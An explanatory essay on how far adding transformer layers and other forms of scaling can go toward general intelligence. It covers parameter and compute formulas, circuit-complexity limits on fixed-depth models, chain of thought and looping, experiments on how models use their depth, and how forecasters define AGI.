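# How far stacking transformer layers can go toward general intelligence, and how forecasters should update on surprising scaling results

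## What a transformer layer is and what counts as scaling

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical early vocabulary held about 50,000 of them. To write a paragraph, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Since about 2018, nearly every such model has been a transformer, a design that repeats one kind of block, called a layer, many times. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Researchers and forecasters have argued for years over whether bigger transformers could lead to general intelligence, and "stack more layers" became the half-joking name for the idea that they could. The phrase doesn't distinguish between the several things a lab can make bigger.

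### One token's path through the stack

In the prompt "I really like", the last token is "like". The network first looks this token up in a table and gets a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as the start of a running total called the residual stream. Each layer reads the total, computes a result and adds it back.

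A layer does this in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "like" with the keys of "I", "really" and "like", turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the three values using those weights. Then it adds the result to the vector at "like". A layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with their own matrices. The feed-forward step works on one token's vector at a time. It expands the vector to about four times its width, applies a simple nonlinear function, shrinks it back and adds the result to the original vector. The next layer repeats both steps with different learned numbers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at "like" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the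 scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues studied what stacking adds by comparing transformers with zero, one and two layers. A transformer with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention lets an earlier token change the odds for the next one. With two layers, the network can form what they call induction heads, which help it pick up a pattern from the prompt and continue it. They found no induction heads in one-layer models. In any transformer, a layer can only build on what earlier layers have added to the running total, which is why these heads need a second layer. But these were toy models without feed-forward steps, and we can't infer from the large gain from a second layer how much a ninety-seventh would add.

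### Depth, width, parameters and compute

Depth is the number of layers. Width is the length of the running vector. Together they nearly fix the number of parameters, the learned numbers in the matrices. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual approximation, which leaves out the token tables at the two ends:

parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

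The 12 comes from counting matrices. Attention uses four of size width × width (for queries, keys, values and output), and the feed-forward step uses two that are each four times as large. A model's size and depth can be chosen separately. GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives about 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had only 6 layers but a width of 4,288.

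Training shows the network a large body of text, measured in tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the way forward. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

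training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters and took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³. At six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3 needs 1.05 × 10¹² operations for each token, which implies a training run of about 300 billion tokens.

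The rule leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the omitted part equals the counted part once the number of tokens in the text is 12 times the model's width. For a model of GPT-3's size, that is about 150,000 tokens. GPT-3 never came near that length, but systems that read whole code repositories can approach it.

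### Log-perplexity

Labs track pretraining with a single number, the log-perplexity, which machine-learning papers also call the cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for each of the other tokens it has to predict. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

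Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", then gives "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.01. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 3.91, 1.39 and 4.61, and their average is 3.30. A better model that gives "chocolate" 0.05 and matches the first on the other two tokens has a lower average, 2.76. Raising e to the average gives the perplexity, which is about 27 for the weaker model and 16 for the stronger one. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

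A model's loss, or log-perplexity, means little unless we know what text it was measured on. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the company's log-perplexities on its internal code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Another lab testing an equally good model on other text would get different values. The loss cannot reach zero because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so a curve that flattens might be close to that minimum or might have stalled above it.

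### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Pretraining is next-token prediction on a huge body of text and code, and it produces a base model. Post-training covers all later changes to the parameters. Some of it is further imitation, using chosen examples of good answers. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Raschka says that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Pachocki likewise describes the later stages as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of the base model, while granting that new algorithms can blur the line. This view credits pretraining with most of the model's ability, so it is a substantive claim as well as a definition.

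Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model of GPT-3's size needs about 7 × 10¹³ operations for a 200-token answer. If it first writes out 20,000 tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, the compute rises about a hundredfold with no change to the parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field's emphasis from training to inference. It also distinguishes the model from its harness, the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks progress on a long task.

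These distinctions can affect what a test score is evidence of. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, complained on the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that the usual tables of scores leave out how long a model may think. Pachocki points out that chain of thought drastically raises ability but does not lower log-perplexity at all, so log-perplexity misses the gain.

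### The scaling hypothesis and three ways to read it

Branwen stated the scaling hypothesis in 2020 as the claim that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale then out of reach. In the strong form, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will follow, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributes to the lab DeepMind, general intelligence also needs large networks, but people must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

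Branwen argues that predicting text could lead to intelligence because a model that has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases can keep lowering its loss only by learning harder things, such as which pronoun fits, whether a character is still alive or what an argument implies. Each gain can look small. If a sentence says that Janelle ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that can work out the pronoun does better than one that guesses between "he" and "she", but the gain averages less than 0.02 bits per character over a whole text. Branwen thought the logic impeccable but for years found it unconvincing, because it doesn't show that a real model would learn these things with a feasible amount of text and compute. The model might need more text than exists, or use its capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because the loss kept falling on trend and the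 model could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

What a lab would have to enlarge is less clear than the slogan suggests, and there are at least three readings.

Stacking more layers, taken literally, means increasing a model's depth and changing nothing else. Hardly any famous model was made that way. GPT-3 has 96 layers to GPT-2's 48, but the parameter formula puts its width at about 12,300, compared with 1,600 for GPT-2. Extra layers account for a factor of 2 in the 117-fold growth in parameters, and extra width accounts for a factor of nearly 60, so GPT-3's success is mostly evidence for something other than adding layers.

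GPT-3 was a test of scaling in the sense of more pretraining of the same kind, where parameters, data and compute all grow but the task remains next-token prediction. Log-perplexity directly measures progress on this task, and researchers have fitted formulas to its decline. But its decline across a company's successive models doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Pachocki attributes the steep drop in OpenAI's losses during 2026 mostly to long-term research together with compute, so the drop reflects better training methods as well as larger runs.

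On the widest reading, scaling means more compute of every kind, including reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and many copies of a model working on one problem. This is arguably closest to what Branwen had in mind. The essay refers to "diverse experiences" rather than text, and describes a much larger transformer, also trained on video and images, at the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. (A note added in 2025 gives the answer "Roughly, yes" to whether this would happen.) But this reading rules out very little. Every leading system uses enormous compute, so if any new training method counts as scaling as long as it uses a lot of compute, almost no success could be evidence against the hypothesis.

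### General intelligence has no agreed test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) also lacks a settled definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ widely and nobody has settled which tasks to include or how to combine the scores. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said much the same. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Two months later, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts on most of the intellectual work that can be done on a computer, and judged that Anthropic's newest model almost met that definition.

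*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems from 0 to 100% against the standard of a well-educated adult, using abilities drawn from human intelligence tests. But forecasters have mostly used other definitions, which differ enough that the same system could count as AGI under one and not under another.

The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets out a checklist that a single unified system must complete. According to Manifold's prediction-market copy of the question, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system has to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it and may send images and audio. A summary in the Manifold discussion *In what year will we have AGI* lists the other requirements. The system must assemble a model car from the instructions written for people, average 90% on a broad multiple-choice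 exam with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first try. A system that could prove new theorems would still fail if it had no robot arm to assemble the car.

Expert surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That covers wiring a house as well as writing software, and it adds a cost condition that Metaculus lacks. The surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. A separate group was asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their 50% date was 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap of about seventy years. An older survey,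 Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly, as the ability to carry out *most* professions as well as a *typical* human.

A much narrower target is the superhuman AI researcher. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster. An AI company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. This target matters because such a system could speed up the development of its successors. By December 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures (2025) was using the same name for an AI that "can fully automate AI R&D", with judgement about research equal to the top human's. These targets need separate forecasts, because a result such as a hard mathematical proof can bring one much closer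 without affecting another.

Two questions remain. The first is how far added layers, larger pretraining runs, or compute used in every way that works can go towards each of these targets. The second is how much forecasters should move their dates when a model does better than expected. Branwen had thought that the curves were starting to bend, and that further growth might be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 reached 175 billion with no bend, which was a real surprise about pretraining. Whether it was also a surprise about reinforcement learning, or about when a machine could replace an AI researcher, depends on how closely those things are tied to the pretraining curves.

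## What a fixed number of layers can compute in theory

Each layer of a transformer can work on all tokens at once, because the computation at every token starts from what the previous layer left in the residual stream. Chips can therefore process a long text in parallel, which is a large part of why big training runs are affordable. But a step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer, so a 96-layer model can do roughly 96 dependent steps before it outputs a token, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. Extra width lets the model do more within each step but doesn't add steps.

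### The bound on a single pass

To find out which problems this rules out, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family can solve when depth stays within a fixed limit for all n and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that this lets a circuit count within a single layer of gates.

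Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in one pass. They assume log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each stored value grows with the logarithm of the text length n. That is enough bits to point to any token in the text, but too few to store the whole text. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything had relied on values with unlimited digits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the basic argument behind such bounds, which is to replace every operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and then join the circuits. Attention needs majority-type gates because it averages n values. Each layer adds a fixed amount of depth, so a fixed number of layers has a fixed total depth, however long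 the text gets.

TC0 is broad enough to include multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up a long list of them. A transformer whose width may grow with the input can in principle solve every problem in the class. Having a fixed number of layers restricts long chains of dependent steps much more than it restricts the total amount of computation.

No one has proven that the problems people care about here lie outside TC0. The usual candidates come from NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take only two inputs but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of n. Every TC0 problem is in NC1. Complexity theorists widely believe that some NC1 problems are not in TC0, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes proving this as a fundamental open problem, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that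 strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three.

AI systems proved a related result in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a computer-checkable proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which polynomials can be computed efficiently with arithmetic operations, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Or Zamir and Ryan Williams then noticed an argument in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs a number of gates that grows faster than the list. Specialists still have to confirm that argument, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports. Neither result would separate TC0 from NC1. The first concerns arithmetic rather than logic gates. The second concerns a problem already in TC0, because a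 circuit can look for duplicates by comparing all pairs at once, so a bound on the circuit's size can't show that any problem lies outside TC0.

### Five cups and n swaps

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and someone makes n swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions. The obvious way to find the final order is to update the current order after each swap, which takes n steps, each dependent on the one before.

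Many people working at once can find the final order faster. For example, eight swaps might exchange places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, and finally 4 and 5. In the first round, four people each combine two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement. The first two swaps together turn ABCDE into BCADE. In the second round, two people combine those results. The first four swaps turn ABCDE into CBAED, and the last four, on their own, would turn ABCDE into EDBAC. That means the last four put the fifth cup first, the fourth second, the second third, the first fourth and the third last. In the third round, one person applies this rule to CBAED and gets DEBCA, the same order as doing the swaps one by one.

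This works because the effect of the last four swaps doesn't depend on where the cups are when those swaps begin. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so n swaps take log2(n) rounds, rounded up, which is 3 rounds for 8 swaps and 10 for 1,024. Combining two rearrangements takes only a table lookup. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

Ten rounds is few, but the number still grows with n, so no fixed number of rounds covers every list of swaps. A cleverer method might avoid this. One exists for two cups, where all that matters is whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and *M²RNN* (2026) places that problem in TC0. But for five cups, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1986 theorem by Barrington, which shows that very shallow circuits can translate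 any NC1 problem into a shuffle of five objects. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class.

The game is an example of a broader kind of task called state tracking. Other hard cases given in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) are following a chess game in certain notations and working out what a program's variables contain after n lines of code. The paper notes that such problems could come up in ordinary next-token prediction.

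### How far a given number of layers reaches

The 2022 theorem holds the number of layers fixed and lets the input grow without end. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this around and worked out how many layers are enough for an input of a given length. Their answer covers every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do by reading its input once from left to right. The cup game is such a task, with 120 states. It is enough to have

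layers = 4 × log2(n), with the logarithm rounded up, + 5

The transformer works by the pairing method, with four layers for each round and five more to set up and finish.

| Swaps | Rounds of pairing | Layers that suffice | Steps if written out one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 64 | 6 | 29 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 262,144 | 18 | 77 | 262,144 |

By this formula GPT-2's 48 layers are enough for 1,024 swaps and GPT-3's 96 layers for about 4 million. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it had more than enough layers for any list of swaps that would fit in its prompt. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 as the limits for models with 32 and 80 layers. Each of those would take one layer more by the formula.)

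Width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length n. GPT-3 grew more in width than in depth over GPT-2, but on this kind of problem its 48 extra layers help more than all the extra width.

They also trained models to test this in practice. The task was the cup game restricted to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, with 100 million training sequences of up to 1,024 moves. One group of models had 6 to 24 layers and a width of 512, and another had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each model, they recorded the furthest position at which it was right at least 95% of the time. Doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula, whereas doubling the width added only about 7 moves. The fits are very good,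 but the constants are rough because each point is the best of several training runs and the width fit uses only four widths.

A transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether a path connects two points in a network, another problem that probably lies outside TC0. The construction for n points also uses n³ filler tokens, or about 2 million for 128 points. If NC differs from P, as is widely conjectured, such a transformer still cannot solve systems of linear equations or evaluate an arbitrary circuit. NC contains the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel, and P contains those that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input length.

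### Writing the steps down

A model that writes out its reasoning gets past the limit without more layers. Each token it writes becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can start from a finished intermediate result. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. In the cups example, the model writes the current order after each swap. Each pass then has only one swap to apply, so a shallow model can follow n swaps in n written steps, for any n.

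*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can directly solve school mathematics problems such as arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations of every length. It also proves that a transformer with five layers can evaluate the expressions, and one with four can solve the equations, if it writes out the working in ordinary notation. Neither has to get wider as the problems get longer. In the paper's experiments, models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and handled inputs longer than those in training.

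Worked solutions give a model more to learn from, but they also help because the model can reread its own steps. Li and colleagues tested this on shuffles of five objects. Some models learned to write the intermediate orders and read them back, while others had the same orders as training targets but couldn't read them back. Only the models that reread their own steps solved the task well. Most of the others scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options.

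How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. With a number of steps proportional to log n, a transformer gains almost nothing, because so few chains are possible that a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. With n steps, it can solve the cup game and every problem like it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that if the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

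With no limit on the length of their chain of thought, transformers can imitate any computer program. The standard proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so at each step it writes down which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the current symbol, it adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol written then. Many of these proofs use an idealised form of attention that gives all its weight to the best-matching tokens, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues for softmax attention, the kind that real models use.

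The written method is slower. For 1,024 swaps, it takes 1,024 sequential passes through the model, while the pairing method takes ten rounds inside one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves call running a large model for a polynomial number of steps "likely intractable in practice".

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token, which gives it more steps in a row without more parameters. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that a single layer, looped about log2(n) times, can solve the cup game for n swaps. They also proved that a looped model can use m loops to reproduce m written steps of another transformer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that looping is strictly more powerful than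 writing out steps when the number of rounds grows only in proportion to log n.

Saunshi and colleagues also trained such models. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, an ordinary 12-layer model got every answer right, a single layer got none right, and one layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right. They then pretrained a 24-layer language model with about a billion parameters and a 12-layer one looped twice, which uses the same compute per token. The looped model predicted text worse, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, and answered fewer factual questions from memory (9.3% against 11.2%). But it solved more mathematical word problems (34.3% against 29.3%).

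Adding a layer gives a model more parameters, which seem to help it store facts, and another sequential step of computation, which seems to help it reason. If that holds for much larger models, part of what people credit to size comes from the number of sequential steps, which a lab can also increase by running the same layers repeatedly or by having the model write out its reasoning.

### From the bound to general intelligence

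In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that their theorem suggested "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". One could go further and argue that no transformer will ever be generally intelligent, because general intelligence needs long serial reasoning and transformers can't do that with a fixed number of layers.

The argument works only if the model has to do all its reasoning in one pass. A model that works through a problem in writing conditions on its own earlier output, which Merrill and Sabharwal said falls outside their setup. Similarly, hardly anyone could glance at a list of 1,024 swaps and name the final order, but anyone patient could work it out with a pencil. No common definition of general intelligence rules out writing things down.

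Even for a single pass, forecasters can't use the theorem to predict where scaling will stop. It applies to models with 10 layers or 10,000, and it only guarantees that each will fail on some sufficiently long input. How long depends on the task. According to the 2025 formula, GPT-3 could track state over inputs far longer than its context window. The theorem also concerns only models that are right on every input, so it doesn't rule out one that is right 99% of the time, although for some problems even good approximations are provably hard.

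The bound is also a weak argument for other architectures, because Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any design that trains as efficiently in parallel as a transformer will face similar limits (the "parallelism tradeoff" of their title). A design that processes tokens strictly in order could escape the bound but would probably give up some of the speed that made scaling possible.

The positive results deserve the same caution. A transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can imitate any program, but that is no evidence that it will be intelligent, since a cheap laptop can do the same. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, usually because someone constructed them by hand, but training may never find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* does address training, and proves that rewarding correct final answers can produce step-by-step reasoning, but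 only with the right training data.

Even on the cup game, a network may not learn to do what it could compute in theory. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% of 40-move shuffles exactly right, although they had trained on shuffles that long. That isn't surprising for so few layers, since six layers would handle only about 23 moves according to the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own trained models. But a looped transformer that ran once per move, and so had enough depth for the problem, didn't learn to solve it exactly either.

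## Experiments that add layers and measure the result

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of their models while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the loss barely changed. The same year, Levine and colleagues published a theory about when extra depth stops helping. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026), the theory predicts that the part of the loss due to having too few layers shrinks exponentially as depth grows, so the best depth rises only with the logarithm of width. Each doubling of width would then justify adding the same number of layers.

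The simplest experiment is to add layers and change nothing else. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same width with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers. Going from 12 to 32 layers increased the parameters from 0.9 to 2.3 billion and lowered perplexity from 13.72 to 13.47. That is a drop of about 0.018 in log-perplexity, which is very little for 2.6 times the parameters. Scores on four standard benchmarks rose by between 1.4 and 3.3 points. The researchers also replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation, and counted the layer as useful if this raised the loss by more than 10%. All 12 layers of the shallowest model were useful by this test, but only 18 of the 32 in the deepest were, so 20 extra layers added 6 useful ones. However, the training setup was the same at every depth, and the larger models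 might have gained more from a longer run.

### Skipping layers in a finished model

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the late layers of existing models do. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran a grade-school maths problem through the model and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They then reran the problem with one layer skipped, passing its input straight to the next layer. If a later layer relied on the skipped one, it now adds something different to the stream, and the relative size of the change shows how strong that reliance was. They kept the largest change over all tokens and several problems, so that a layer that matters only rarely would still show up.

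Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the stack changed much of what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half changed little of it, even though the late layers mattered just as much for next-token prediction. In a variant, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. So the late layers don't seem to produce intermediate results that the model uses again later. The researchers think these layers mostly refine the probabilities for the current token. This fits with another test, in which applying the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway up the stack gave predictions that started to resemble the final ones at around the same midpoint.

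Csordás and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) with Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's. If the large model used its 20 extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have no good match in the small model. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, with the middle of one model matching the middle of the other. They conclude that the deeper model is a "stretched out" version of the shallower one and does similar work in smaller steps.

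That conclusion may be a little too strong. The maps show where the match is closest, but whatever makes the 14B model better could be in the part they fail to predict. The same paper also finds that the deeper of 132 open base models generally score better, even after controlling for other measures of scale.

### Reasoning models and harder problems

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 models use more of their layers on harder problems or after training to reason at length. Their main measure of effective depth is the layer at which the stack switches from partly erasing what is in the residual stream to strengthening it. To test the effect of reasoning training, they compared base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought.

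| Qwen 2.5 size | Layers | Base model, everyday text | Base model, contest maths | Reasoning model, contest maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| 7B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |

The switch comes roughly 60 to 70% of the way through the layers in every row. Reasoning training hardly changes where it happens, which suggests that these models got better at maths by writing more steps rather than by computing more in each forward pass.

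The percentage is uncertain. When Hu and colleagues instead measured how early the model's predictions start to resemble its final ones, effective depth was usually 75 to 97% of the stack, but in one case it was layer 1. They acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use "effective depth" for a different score, based on how similar the stream is from layer to layer. Models with 32 to 64 layers score between 1.15 and 2.30, as if they had only about two distinct layers. But the residual stream is a running total, so it changes slowly whatever the layers add. They prove that even L layers whose additions have nothing in common would score only 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 for any number of layers. Low scores therefore don't show that layers are idle. The skipping experiments may have a milder form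 of the same problem, since a late layer's addition is a small share of a large total and removing it can't change later inputs much.

Some evidence also suggests that models use more depth on harder problems. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. The answer was always a single token, so the model had to work it out in one pass, and the number of links in the chain set the difficulty. Earlier studies had averaged over all the tokens of long answers, which could hide such an effect. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Small models showed little of this pattern. Fine-tuning on the task made it clearer, so a fixed use of depth seems to result partly from pretraining.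 The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters.

### Why loss might fall in inverse proportion to depth

Liu and colleagues tried to put a number on what a layer is worth. They took about 200 training results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and fitted the loss as a sum of separate parts:

loss = a / width^0.98 + b / depth^1.2 + c / tokens^0.30 + a floor

The depth exponent is consistent with 1, given its error of ±0.3. If it is 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

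Their explanation is averaging. If each middle layer makes a similar, slightly wrong attempt at the same correction, and the errors are independent, the average of *n* attempts has a typical error proportional to 1/√*n*. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/*n*. In the models they examined, the middle layers did make small, even changes to nearly every token. These changes shrank in inverse proportion to the model's depth, and those made by neighbouring layers were largely unrelated. If the layers were instead small steps along one smooth path, the loss should eventually fall as 1/*n*³, and small networks they trained on such a path came close to that rate.

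Some layers still do different jobs. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to retrieve facts about the Space Needle and then pick out the city. Liu and colleagues found separate groups of layers for these two steps and think that averaging happens within each group. They say they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same curve.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) assume that the exponents for width and depth are exactly 1 and calculate the best shape, meaning the ratio of width to depth. For the Chinchilla models, the best ratio is about 64, but any ratio from 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by less than 5%. That would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape had so little effect.

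Their formula also limits how much adding layers alone can help. In a model that makes the best use of its training compute, limited data accounts for half of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth. Doubling the number of layers would therefore remove a twelfth of the reducible loss, and adding infinitely many would remove a sixth. With unlimited data, limited depth would still account for only a third of the reducible loss.

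### Depth and width at 100 times the compute

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, go further and argue that extra layers do harm beyond some critical depth. They trained 30 models of up to about 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417, while a wider 32-layer model had a loss of 2.298. The difference of 0.12 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) means the deeper model had about 13% higher perplexity. They also conclude that the best depth grows as compute to the power 0.12 and the best width as compute to the power 0.34.

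For 100 times more compute, those exponents give about 1.7 times the depth (100^0.12) and about 4.8 times the width (100^0.34). Liu and Gore keep the ratio of width to depth fixed, so both grow as compute to the power 1/6. The last two columns follow from the formulas for parameters and training compute.

| For 100 times the compute | Depth | Width | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
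| Fahim and Karim | × 1.7 | × 4.8 | × 40 | × 2.5 |
| Liu and Gore | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 10 | × 10 |

Starting from GPT-3's 96 layers, that is about 170 layers by one rule and 210 by the other.

The first row deserves much less trust. Fahim and Karim derived the two exponents using constants from Kaplan and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own runs, and the formula they print gives 0.28 for both depth and width. The 0.12-nat gap comes from one run of each model, with the same peak learning rate for both shapes, although deep and wide networks may need different ones. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two models had more parameters. Both shapes fall within the range where Liu and Gore expect almost no difference.

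Their working rule for critical depth also has a problem. By that rule, GPT-3 is four times too deep and should have had about 23 layers. The rule allows about 19 layers for the width of their best 3-billion-parameter model, which had 40.

Other evidence does support growing width faster than depth. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) finds that keeping depth constant is close to optimal for particle-physics models of 10 to 100 million parameters. It also notes that deeper networks take longer to run for the same theoretical compute, because their layers have to run in order. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory can't justify a fixed ratio of width to depth as the best use of compute.

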